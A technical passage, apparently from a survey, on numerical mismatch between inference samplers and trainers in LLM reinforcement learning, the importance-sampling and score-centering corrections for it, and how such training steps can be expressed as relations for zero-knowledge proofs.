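Quantization and old weights widen the gap. The same group measured several samplers for the 7-billion-weight student. The last column shows each average multiplied by 5,000.

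| Sampler | Average log *q* − log *p* per token | Over 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, current weights | 0.0008 | 4 |
| BF16, weights up to eight versions old | 0.0028 | 14 |
| FP8 except in the first and last layers, current weights | 0.0099 | 50 |
| BF16 weights, whole attention cache in FP8 | 0.68 | 3,400 |

The same number format can produce gaps of very different sizes. In the last row, nearly all of the error came from the first layer's cache, where this model stores unusually large values that FP8 rounds coarsely. Keeping that layer's cache in BF16 reduced the average from 0.68 to 0.0063. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, storing every layer's cache in FP8 caused a gap of only 0.0041.

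The policy lag in the second row is small because this study used a learning rate of one millionth and let the sampler's weights fall at most eight versions behind the trainer's. A larger learning rate or a longer delay between weight copies makes the lag much larger, as it did for Li and colleagues.

### The same disturbance at different probabilities

An average of δ mixes two things, how much the programs disagree and how sure the model was. Yu, Zhao and colleagues separate them with an identity for the ratio *k* = *p*/*q*, which is e^δ when the weights are the same. Probabilities have odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a token with probability 0.9 has odds of 9. Let ε be the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the sampled token:

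$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Exponentiating both sides gives

$$e^{\varepsilon} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q}$$

Multiplying by 1 − *p* leaves *p*(1 − *q*)/*q* on the right, which equals *p*/*q* − *p*. Adding *p* to both sides gives the identity:

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Take a log-odds difference of ε = 1 in both cases below:

- For *p* = 0.9, *k* = 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 1.17, so *q* is 0.768.
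- For *p* = 0.1, *k* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.718 = 2.55, so *q* is 0.039.

The same disturbance changes a likely token's ratio by 17% and an unlikely token's ratio by 155%. The identity is also asymmetric in ε. With ε = −1, the ratio is 0.94 for the likely token and 0.43 for the unlikely one. *k* can never fall below *p*, but it can grow without limit when ε is large and positive and *p* is small.

Changes in the logits determine ε. Suppose the sampler's logit for token *j* is the trainer's logit plus a shift *d*_j. Then

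$$\varepsilon = -d_a + \log \sum_{j \neq a} w_j\, e^{d_j}$$

where *a* is the sampled token and *w*_j is the probability that the trainer would give token *j* if *a* were ruled out. If the sampler's logit for *a* is 1 too low and all other logits agree, ε is exactly 1, whatever the value of *p*.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether ε is unrelated to the model's confidence, using 12.3 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model. The typical size of ε varied by a factor of only 1.8 across confidence levels, but the typical size of log *k* fell from about 0.115 for tokens with *p* below 0.5 to about 0.00001 for tokens with *p* above 0.999. This high-confidence group contained 29% of the tokens. An average δ near zero therefore partly reflects how many tokens were nearly certain, and errors can still be noticeable at the positions where the model had a real choice.

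### Why mixture-of-experts models have extreme errors

A mixture-of-experts layer holds many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. A small gating network scores the experts, and the layer runs those with the highest scores, for example the top four. If the fourth and fifth experts have nearly equal scores, rounding differences can swap them, and the sampler and the trainer then send the token through different weights. Because the choice of experts is discrete, the tiny error in the scores becomes a much larger error in the layer's output, which feeds every later layer.

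Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on a dense model, Qwen1.5-14B, and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. They sampled up to eight answers to each of 2,500 math problems with vLLM, then recomputed the probabilities with the Transformers library, using the same weights and BF16 in both. The table gives the log-odds difference ε for the sampled tokens.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
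|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | 12.4 million | 12.3 million |
| Standard deviation of ε | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Share of tokens with ε beyond ±1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Size that 99.9% of tokens stay below | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Largest value | 2.1 | 19.4 |

The figures leave out tokens whose probability rounded to exactly 1, because their odds are infinite. The standard deviations differ by a factor of three, but the extremes differ far more. A log-odds difference of 19.4 means that the two programs' odds for the same token differ by a factor of about 260 million.

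These measurements make the original example from Yao and colleagues harder to explain by rounding. Qwen2.5-32B is dense, yet for some of its tokens, one of vLLM and FSDP gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. In a separate check of 6,000 positions on the dense Qwen1.5 model, the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens never differed by more than 1.00. The larger model may behave differently, and 6,000 positions is a small sample, but a difference in settings or bookkeeping could also have contributed.

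To check whether routing causes the long tail, Yu, Zhao and colleagues recorded which four experts each program picked in each of the 24 layers, again at 6,000 positions. The programs disagreed in 3.69 layers per position on average and agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The standard deviation of the differences in log-probability grew with the number of disagreements, from 0.240 where the programs agreed in every layer to 0.457 where they disagreed in seven or more.

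Even where the two programs agree on routing at the current position, the figure is 0.240, about three times the dense model's 0.079. Routing differences at earlier tokens could explain this, since they change the internal representations that later tokens depend on. Testing that explanation requires tokens with no earlier routing disagreement, and only 0.25% of tokens qualified. The researchers therefore call routing disagreement a major amplifier of the tail but not its only source. Settling the question would require forcing both programs to use the same experts and measuring the mismatch that remains.

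A proof about a mixture-of-experts model would have to include the routing. Otherwise, the sampling claim could be correct for the sampler and the update claim correct for the trainer, even though the two programs sent the same token to different experts.

### Training with the gap removed

Ordinary runs don't easily show whether errors of this size affect training, because training can fail for many other reasons, such as a bad learning rate or a flawed reward. Isolating the effect of these errors requires a comparison run with exactly zero numerical discrepancy. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact for this purpose, a sampler whose log-probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit.

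VeXact shares its model code with FSDP, which also loads VeXact's kernels when it starts. The kernels are batch-invariant and include one for mixture-of-experts layers. The attention kernel never splits its sum over earlier tokens. To run at a practical speed, VeXact processes long prompts in chunks and replays recorded sequences of GPU commands. It can also spread a model over several GPUs by placing whole layers on each, so that no sum is split between GPUs.

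The main experiment used REINFORCE because it takes one gradient step per batch and has no ratio or clipping that could hide the effect. The researchers trained each model twice, once with vLLM as the sampler and once with VeXact, and tested the models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It trained on a set of math problems with 512 responses per step, each up to 20,480 tokens long, on 64 H100 GPUs. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on the competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the competition problems. The dense Qwen3-1.7B, trained with 64 responses per step, showed the same pattern,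 with reward and gradients that became unstable with vLLM and were much steadier with VeXact.

A second set of runs trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The VeXact run held a training reward of about 0.93. vLLM failed in both modes of supplying the old probability for GRPO's ratio:

- When the trainer recomputed the old probability, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps and partly recovered. It collapsed after step 1,610 and was close to zero from about step 1,665.
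- When the sampler supplied the old probability, the reward declined to about 0.4 without collapsing.

Developers often monitor the average log-ratio between new and old probabilities to estimate how far the policy has moved. In the recomputed mode, this average stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. It couldn't reveal the problem because it compared two of the trainer's probabilities and left out the sampler's *q*.

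The researchers then looked for the cause in each mode. With recomputed probabilities, the ratio has the wrong denominator, and they found that this distorts the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones. The error therefore pushes the updates in a consistent direction instead of averaging out like random noise.

If the sampler supplies the old probability, the denominator of the probability ratio is correct, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's log *p*. An update can therefore improve the trainer's version of the model without improving the version that generates text. The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-8K, a set of school math problems, and recomputing the log-probabilities of earlier tokens after the weights changed. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more probable, and tokens with a negative advantage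 less probable. Over the first 10 steps, 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, and none did with VeXact.

VeXact's perfect score is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that makes one token more probable can easily make another less probable, even when the sampler and the trainer agree exactly. The test also covered only ten steps of one small model. The difference between the two samplers is therefore better evidence than the exact percentage.

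The experiments are good evidence that numerical discrepancy alone can destabilize training, since only the sampler changed between paired runs. The researchers also repeated the GRPO comparison with two other random seeds, a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a different set of problems, and VeXact was more stable each time. But the 30-billion-weight result rests on a single seed, the dense models are small, and nearly all the tasks are mathematics, as the researchers acknowledge. The runs also do not establish how much discrepancy is too much, because each comparison has only two levels, ordinary vLLM's and zero.

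Besides distillation, Yu, Wang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight student with REINFORCE and GRPO for 200 steps, using samplers with increasingly large gaps from the trainer. At vLLM's normal gap of 0.0008 nats per token, neither method failed. REINFORCE failed at 0.0099, about 12 times the normal gap, losing 63 percentage points of accuracy on held-out problems. GRPO still worked at that gap but failed at 0.0485, about 60 times the normal one.

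That doesn't contradict the VeXact results, because 200 steps may be too few for a slow failure to appear. The 30-billion-weight run started to degrade only after step 280, and the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities took more than 1,600 steps to collapse completely. Yu, Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B without any correction for 87 steps, and its average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 67.8 to 68.3%. The healthy runs in both short studies were too short to rule out a slow failure at the normal level of discrepancy. The two reinforcement learning runs at that level had also not measurably improved the 7-billion-weight student by step 100, so they could show a breakdown but not a loss of learning.

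## What importance-sampling corrections compute

Making the inference engine and the trainer compute bit-identical results removes the numerical mismatch, but most developers keep their fast inference engine and change the update instead. They multiply each token's gradient by a factor, drop some tokens, or subtract a correction term. These rules produce different model weights from the same tokens and rewards, so a proof of the update has to state which rule the trainer used.

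### Reweighting the sampler's tokens

Importance weighting uses samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. The trainer wants the average of some quantity *f* under *p*, but the tokens come from *q*. Multiplying each sampled token by *k* = *p*/*q* fixes this, because *q* cancels:

$$\sum_v q_v\,\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,f_v = \sum_v p_v f_v$$

Suppose only three tokens, X, Y and Z, can come next. The sampler gives them probabilities (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and the trainer gives them (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), a far larger gap than rounding usually causes. Dividing the trainer's probabilities by the sampler's gives weights of 0.857, 1.071 and 5. The sampler draws Z one-fifth as often as the trainer would, so each Z counts five times.

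This is right on average but noisy. Z accounts for 2% of the draws but 95% of the variance of the weights. If the sampler had given Z a probability of 0.001, its weight would have been 100. The weights always average 1, but their variance has no upper limit.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured the disagreement term e^ε in their identity *k* = *p* + (1 − *p*)e^ε on a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. The term averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme tokens dominate. These raw figures overstate the damage, because including the factor 1 − *p* reduces the average square to 22.9. That still makes their upper bound on the error of the weighted gradient more than twenty times the corresponding bound without weights.

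A weight on each token also corrects only the choice of that token. The text before and after it, which determined the reward, still came from the sampler. Weighting the whole response by the product of its token ratios would correct for that text too, but the noise would grow with length. The 5,000-token responses from ordinary vLLM have an average log ratio of −4 nats per response. If the log ratios are roughly normal, the median weight would be about 0.02, and 8% of the responses would carry 92% of the total weight.

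### Three probabilities for one token

The split into numerical discrepancy and policy lag uses three probabilities for each token:

- *q*, the sampler's probability when it drew the token
- *p*_old, the trainer's probability at the weights the sampler used
- *p*_θ, the trainer's probability at its current weights

The mismatch ratio *k* = *p*_old/*q* captures the discrepancy, and the update ratio ρ = *p*_θ/*p*_old captures the lag. One of the two modes in Li's documentation corrects them separately. The trainer recomputes *p*_old, clips ρ as usual, and multiplies the result by a weight *w* based on *k*:

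$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

In the other mode, the clipped ratio is *p*_θ/*q*, so an additional weight would count the correction twice.

Take a token with a positive advantage, *q* = 0.24, *p*_old = 0.25 and *p*_θ = 0.29, and let the clip limit be 1.2.

- If the trainer recomputes the old probability and uses no weight, the ratio is 1.16 and the token's gradient counts 1.16 times.
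- If the sampler supplies the old probability, the ratio is 1.208. This exceeds the limit, so the token contributes nothing.
- If the trainer recomputes the old probability and applies the mismatch weight of 1.042, the token counts 1.208 times, because the clip applies only to ρ.

All three are legitimate implementations, and they produce different weights θ′.

When the weight contains the current *p*_θ, the trainer must also treat the weight as a constant during backpropagation. Otherwise the gradient of (*p*_θ/*q*) log *p*_θ is (*p*_θ/*q*)(1 + log *p*_θ) times the gradient of log *p*_θ. The factor 1 + log *p*_θ is negative when *p*_θ is below about 0.37, so training would make a good but unlikely token even less likely.

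### Caps and masks

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling in their August 2025 post. It limits the weight to a maximum *C*, commonly 2:

$$w = \min(k,\ C)$$

Several open-source training libraries, including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, adopted the correction within weeks. A later paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025), reports that it improves ordinary BF16 training and lets an 8-bit sampler match the results of a BF16 one.

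IcePop, a rule from the developer Ling Team, instead gives a token weight *k* if *k* lies between two bounds and drops it otherwise. Both ideas also exist for whole responses, with the product of the token ratios in place of *k*. Li points out that an upper bound on the product works against long answers. With an average ratio of 1.1 per token, the product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100, so the rule discards the longer answer even though its tokens match equally well. Using the geometric mean of the ratios avoids this, because it is 1.1 for both answers.

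*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tested importance-sampling correction rules against a GRPO run whose sampler matched the trainer bit for bit. Capping the token weights and also dropping responses with a large total mismatch came closest to that run. Dropping responses worked better when the rule used *p*_old/*q* than *p*_θ/*q*. The combination can nearly undo the damage from mismatch in that setting, but finding good thresholds required the bit-identical run.

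A fixed cap ignores how sure the model was. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which Yu, Zhao and colleagues introduced, caps the disagreement e^ε at 1 + λ. Their identity turns this into a cap on the weight that depends on *p*:

$$w = p + (1-p)\min(e^{\varepsilon},\ 1+\lambda) = \min\big(k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With their default λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with *p* = 0.1 and 1.23 for a token with *p* = 0.9. They never let 1 − *p* fall below 0.005 in the formula, because for nearly certain tokens the cap would otherwise be so close to 1 that the rule would trim rounding error in the stored log-probabilities.

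The table gives the average accuracy of three mixture-of-experts models on five math benchmarks, in percent. Training used school math problems, with three seeds per method.

| Model | No correction | Exact ratio | Cap of 2 | IcePop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99 | 32.48 | 31.40 | 34.18 | 34.78 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83 | 35.47 | 36.02 | 36.73 | 37.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26 | 68.72 | 69.14 | 68.99 | 69.88 |

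CIS had the highest mean each time, but its lead over IcePop was 0.4 to 0.9 points, about as large as the spread between seeds. The exact ratio also did better than using no correction on two of the three models, so its large variance did not ruin these short runs.

The settings matter more than the choice among reasonable rules. On the smallest model, removing the 0.005 floor lowered CIS's average from 34.78 to 29.02, below the uncorrected run. With a fixed cap of 1.13, which affects about as many tokens as CIS does, the average fell to 8.88. When the smallest weights were raised in addition to capping the largest, it fell to 6.01.

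### Drift under a constant advantage

Suppose that at some point in a response the advantage is the same number *A* whichever token comes next. There is nothing to learn there, so the average update should be zero. Write *g*_v for the gradient of log *p*_v, which statisticians call the score. If the tokens come from *p*, the average update is indeed zero:

$$A\sum_v p_v\, g_v = A\sum_v \nabla_\theta\, p_v = A\,\nabla_\theta \sum_v p_v = A\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

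If the tokens come from *q*, the sum no longer cancels:

$$A\sum_v q_v\, g_v = -A\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

When *A* is positive, this is a gradient step that shrinks the KL divergence from *q* to *p*, so the trainer learns to imitate the sampler, as in supervised training on the sampler's text. When *A* is negative, the step moves the trainer away from the sampler.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this term drift. For advantages that do vary, they split the average update into drift and a useful signal:

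$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,g] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\bar g}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(A,\,g)}_{\text{signal}}, \qquad \bar g = \sum_v q_v\, g_v$$

Only the covariance depends on which token led to which reward. Subtracting GRPO's group average makes the advantages average to zero over a group of responses but not at each position, so it does not remove the drift. The expected advantage is positive for a partial answer that is on track to be correct and negative for one that already contains a mistake.

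Imitating another model is normally harmless, but Marek and Ryabinin argue that the resulting drift is dangerous here because the trainer regularly copies its weights to the sampler. The sampler's arithmetic then adds the same bias to the new weights, so the model being imitated moves along with the trainer. They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B by adding a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights. Training with capped importance weights was stable at the smallest offset, but collapsed at about step 180 with a larger one and step 40 with the largest. This fits the slow collapses seen with ordinary vLLM, although the offsets were deliberately severe and Marek and Ryabinin use them only as a stand-in for long runs with a small mismatch.

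The exact ratio removes drift because the weighted average of the scores equals their average under *p*, which is zero. Capping the ratio brings back part of the drift, and the three-token example shows how much. The derivative of log *p*_v with respect to the logit of token *u* is 1 − *p*_u if *u* is the same token as *v*, and −*p*_u otherwise. Without correction, a constant advantage of 1 therefore moves the logits by *q* − *p* = (0.10, −0.02, −0.08).

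With a cap of 2, Z's weight falls from 5 to 2. Multiplying each weight by the sampler's probability gives masses of (0.60, 0.30, 0.04). These add up to 0.94, so they are not a probability distribution and match neither *p* nor *q*. The logit of token *u* moves by the token's mass minus 0.94*p*_u, so X's logit moves by 0.60 − 0.564 = 0.036.

| Rule | Weight of Z | Masses of X, Y, Z | Drift in the logits of X, Y, Z |
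|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.100, −0.020, −0.080 |
| Cap of 2 | 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.04 | 0.036, 0.018, −0.054 |
| CIS with λ = 2.3 | 3.07 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.061 | 0.023, 0.012, −0.035 |
| Mask outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0 | 0.060, 0.030, −0.090 |
| Exact ratio | 5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |

The cap shrinks the drift but also changes its direction. It raises the logit of Y, although the sampler gives Y less probability than the trainer does. The mask lowers the logit of Z more than leaving the drift uncorrected would. IcePop's default bounds of 0.5 and 5 are wider and would not mask Z here.

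### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove drift by subtracting the sampler's average score from the score of the sampled token *a*:

$$A\,(g_a - \bar g)$$

The average of *g*_a − ḡ under *q* is zero by construction, so a constant advantage has no effect on average, however far apart *p* and *q* are. The rule needs no ratio or threshold.

Score centering removes the false push, but the learning signal still follows the sampler's probabilities. Suppose Z has an advantage of 1 in the example, and X and Y have 0. Training on the trainer's own samples would raise Z's logit by 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 on average. The cap of 2 raises it by 0.036, and score centering raises it by 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. With centering, the trainer therefore learns about this rare token at about a fifth of the proper speed.

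Computing ḡ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3's 152,000 tokens and a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each, that comes to about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the 128 most probable tokens at each position, the set *H*, and fill in the rest with the trainer's own probabilities, scaled by a factor κ so that the total is right. The loss for one token becomes

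$$L = -A\Big(\log p_a - \sum_{v\in H} \mathrm{sg}\big[q_v - \kappa\, p_v\big]\,\log p_v\Big)$$

where sg marks a factor that the trainer treats as a constant. Using 128 or even 32 tokens performed as well as the full vocabulary in all their tests.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on math problems with increasingly coarse samplers. With an FP8 sampler, uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. With a 4-bit attention cache, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and the cap of 2 reached 51%. With 8-bit integer weights and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30%, the cap 12% and every other method less than 5%. These responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, and most of the weaker methods were run with only one seed. The large gap in the last test is good evidence that score centering works better under extreme quantization,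 but at milder levels the cap did about as well.

The score can also be centered after it is weighted. The update is then *A* times the difference between the weighted score and its average under the sampler. Subtracting this average removes the drift that capping the weight reintroduces.

### Quantized samplers and stale samplers

A correction that works for numerical discrepancy can fail for policy lag. Li and colleagues compared the correction rules on Qwen3-0.6B, with three runs per rule. They tested numerical discrepancy using their FP8 sampler with current weights, and policy lag using their BF16 sampler with the initial weights. The table gives each trained model's KL divergence from a normally trained model, divided by the divergence between two normal runs, so a value near 1 means ordinary run-to-run variation. Accuracy is on held-out arithmetic puzzles, where normal training reached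 46.5% and the untrained model scored 8.2%.

| Correction | Quantized: divergence | Quantized: accuracy | Stale: divergence | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO, old probability from just before each batch | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Cap of 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Cap of 2 with centering | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |
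| Discrepancy-lag correction | – | – | 1.9 | 31.7% |

Under quantization, training stays close to the baseline with the cap, score centering, or both. Under stale weights, centering alone falls behind and the importance weight becomes necessary. The baseline is vLLM in BF16 with current weights, which has a small discrepancy of its own, so the table does not show how any rule compares with bit-identical programs.

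Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop. Removing the drift is enough for the numerical discrepancy, which is roughly constant. With policy lag, any bias that a correction leaves behind makes the next update larger, which increases the next lag. Weighting by the ratio interrupts this loop until a few tokens carry most of the weight. The effective sample size, which is one divided by the average squared ratio, measures this concentration. At 0.5, the weighted batch is about as informative as an equally weighted batch with half as many tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B, capped weighting failed at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below 0.5.

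Their discrepancy-lag correction treats the two sources separately. It weights each token by the update ratio ρ = *p*_θ/*p*_old, with PPO's clip, and subtracts the sampler's average of the weighted score:

$$A_t\Big(m_t\,\rho_t\, g_{a_t} - \sum_v q_v\, m_v\, \rho_v\, g_v\Big)$$

*m* is 1 inside the clip range and 0 outside it. The ratio corrects for the lag, and the subtraction corrects for the numerical discrepancy. When the effective sample size falls below 0.5, the trainer copies its weights to the sampler. On Qwen3-1.7B, the new method reached 51.9% accuracy, against 57.6% for normal training and 0.5% for the cap alone. Without the copying rule, two of three runs ended below the untrained model's accuracy. In single runs on Qwen3-8B, however, the cap with centering did slightly better than the new method, 51.8% against 49.6%. The new method was also slower, taking 113 seconds per step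 on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 53 for the cap.

Two implementations can both be called PPO and still behave differently under stale weights. Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO kept training, while Li and colleagues found that it collapsed. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the old probability. Marek and Ryabinin took it from the sampler, whereas Li and colleagues took it from the trainer just before each batch, which leaves the lag out of the ratio.

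Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Regularized Score Centering* that centering can fail once the trainer moves far from the sampler. They penalize the KL divergence from the trainer to the sampler to keep the two close during training. Combined with capped weights, the method performed best on all six multi-step tasks, such as online shopping and games, and improved on unpenalized centering by 14.3% on one of them. They estimate the sampler's average score from extra tokens drawn at the same positions, so the update depends on random draws that never appear in the response.

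### The update claim with a correction

Without a correction, a proof's claim about the update depends on the weights, tokens, rewards and optimizer state. Most corrections also require numbers that only the sampler can supply.

| Update | Numbers needed from the sampler | Extra work for the trainer | Behavior at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | None | No threshold |
| PPO or GRPO, old probability recomputed | None | Forward pass at the old weights | Gradient jumps to zero |
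| REINFORCE with a cap or CIS | *q* of the sampled token | None | Weight stops growing |
| REINFORCE with IcePop's mask | *q* of the sampled token | None | Weight jumps to zero |
| Score centering | *q* of 128 tokens | None | No threshold |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | *q* of 128 tokens | Forward pass at the sampler's weights | Gradient jumps to zero |

A statement such as "the developer trained with GRPO" therefore does not fully specify the computation. The relation must specify where the old probability comes from, the cap or bounds, any floor, and which factors are treated as constants. For score centering, it must also specify the number of stored tokens and the formula for the rest of the vocabulary.

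The sampler's log-probabilities become part of the witness, and the prover has to commit to them along with the tokens. For the batch of 1,024 responses above, one 32-bit log-probability per token takes about 0.13 gigabytes, and 128 per token take about 17 gigabytes, not counting the accompanying token IDs. Collecting them can also slow generation. Marek and Ryabinin measured a slowdown below 1% with their own sampler, but generation took about twice as long in Li and colleagues' vLLM runs.

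Thresholds matter because a proof usually runs an integer model, whose probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's. If IcePop's upper bound is 5, a token with a ratio of 4.99 gets a weight of 4.99, but a token with a ratio of 5.01 gets a weight of 0. A tiny difference between the two models can therefore remove a heavily weighted token from the update. With a cap, the difference changes the weight by no more than it changes the ratio, and score centering has no such cutoff.

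Inside the proof, *p* is the integer model's probability, so the ratio corrects for the gap between the sampler and the integer model. The trainer's floating-point probabilities do not appear in the statement being proved. The sampler's *q* still comes from outside the proof, so proving the formula shows that the prover used the committed value correctly, but not that the sampler drew the token with that probability. Only a scheme that fixes the sampling noise in advance avoids relying on the reported value.

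## Why the textbook on-policy step fails as a provable relation

Corrections such as capped importance weights exist because the sampler and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The textbook training step cannot represent this difference, because it uses one symbol, *p*_θ, for both the distribution that generates the tokens and the distribution whose logarithm the trainer differentiates. A developer who wants to prove the step would naturally build the same assumption into the relation. The prover would commit to the weights θ once, then show that the model with those weights sampled the tokens and that the update from θ to θ′ used the same model's log-probabilities.

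The reasoning behind this design runs as follows:

1. A proof certifies an exactly defined function.
2. The relation should describe the computation that the developer ran.
3. Sampling and training evaluate the same function.
4. Therefore one committed model suffices for both the sampling claim and the update claim.

The textbook relation assumes that sampling and training evaluate the same function, which is false on ordinary software. Its other two premises hold only with qualifications, and those qualifications limit what could replace the relation.

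### Turning sampling into a function

A verifier cannot tell from a single token whether a program drew it at random, so the relation must take the randomness as an input. Given a distribution and a random number *u* between 0 and 1, the cumulative rule determines the token. It adds the probabilities in vocabulary order and picks the first token at which the running total exceeds *u*. For probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the running totals are 0.665, 0.910 and 1, so *u* = 0.8 selects the second token.

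*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines a relation of this kind for a server that answers a client's prompt. The statement contains a commitment to the weights, the prompt, the output, the sampling settings and a random value that the client picks. A hash of everything except the output gives a seed that determines every *u*. The relation holds if the rule selects exactly the output's tokens and the output ends at a stop token or at the length limit. Without the stopping condition, a server could cut answers short, because every shortened version of a valid answer would also be valid.

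The prover must not control the seed. If the random numbers were part of the witness, a prover who wanted a token with probability 0.002 could pick a *u* inside that token's 0.002-wide interval. Proving that some random number leads to the token would exclude almost nothing, because this is true of every token with nonzero probability. A training step has no client, so an auditor or a public source of randomness has to supply the seed after the developer has committed to θ.

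### Floating point as an exact definition

A proof system checks equations between integers, so the computation has to be written as integer equations. Solberg argues that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs, because its results also depend on the kernel, the batch shape and the order of additions. A proof therefore needs an exactly defined integer function.

The IEEE 754 standard defines floating-point arithmetic exactly, including the number formats, the rounding rules and the treatment of special cases such as infinity. *TorchLean* (2026) implements FP32 arithmetic bit for bit in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *Spec2Weights* (2026) gives conditions under which a small FP32 network returns the same result as it would with exact fractions, whatever order the hardware adds in.

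These results don't apply to a language model on a GPU. IEEE 754 specifies the result of a single addition, but not the order of the thousands of additions in a matrix product. Tensor cores also follow undocumented rounding rules, and the guarantee in *Spec2Weights* requires FP32 or wider for every multiplication and addition, while language models usually run in BF16. A developer could still define a floating-point function exactly by specifying the hardware, the kernels and the batch size. The premise therefore requires the developer to choose one function among many, but not to use integers.

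Integers are used mainly because arithmetic on them takes less work to prove. To add two floating-point numbers, a processor compares their exponents, shifts one number to line up with the other, adds them, rescales the sum and rounds it. A proof needs extra equations for each of these steps, whereas integer addition is a single basic operation of the proof system.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimated the difference in proving time between floating-point and integer versions of Qwen2.5-14B. The model has 48 layers, called blocks, each with seven large matrix multiplications. Proving these in full in floating point would have taken too much computation, so the researchers proved eight output columns of each and scaled the time up in proportion to the full width. They measured the integer version, which uses 16-bit weights and activations (the intermediate values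 passed between layers), at full width.

| Proving time for one input token | Floating point | Integers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight output columns of one multiplication | 19.0 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| All seven multiplications of one block | 33.87 hours (estimated) | 95.46 seconds |

At this rate, all 48 blocks would take about 67 days for a single token. The estimate is low in one respect, because it leaves out the softmax, the normalization and every other nonlinear step.

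Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, however, because the two versions use different proof systems. The integer system takes only about 11 times as long for 5,120 columns as for eight, while the estimate assumes that floating-point proving time grows in strict proportion to the number of columns. At eight columns, where both times were measured, the gap is 17-fold. Yoon and colleagues also compared the two number formats using the same general-purpose prover. For a simple score over 4,096 token probabilities, the floating-point program needed 19 times as many processor steps as the whole-number program. Proving took 91 seconds against 33, with about 25 seconds of fixed overhead in each. So the factor of more than a thousand may be specific to this pair of systems, but floating point took much more work to prove in both tests.

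Even if proving floating-point arithmetic took little compute, the textbook relation would still fail, because the developer would have to choose between the sampler's floating-point function and the trainer's.

### The integer model as a third distribution

The alternative is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes it as standard in proof systems for machine learning. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.37 became 95 at a scale of 256. An activation of 1.5 becomes 384 at the same scale. Their product is 36,480, and dividing by 256 to return to the original scale gives 142.5, which the integer model rounds down to 142. This represents 0.5547, while the exact product is 0.555.

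The prover shows that the division is correct with one equation and one range check:

$$36{,}480 = 256 \times 142 + 128, \qquad 0 \le 128 < 256$$

Without the range check, a cheating prover could claim 141 with a remainder of 384. Deep networks need rounding steps because, without them, the scales multiply from layer to layer until the numbers no longer fit below the prime. *Bionetta* (2025) describes this problem in an earlier tool, where the scale per weight cannot exceed about 10^(76/ℓ) for a network with ℓ layers. For 30 layers the limit is about 340, which leaves less than three decimal digits of precision.

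The prover also has to show that no sum exceeds the prime. Solberg uses a 31-bit prime and proves a bound for every step. Without these bounds, a result could be correct modulo the prime but differ from the true one by a multiple of it, and a cheating prover could use this to change the computation.

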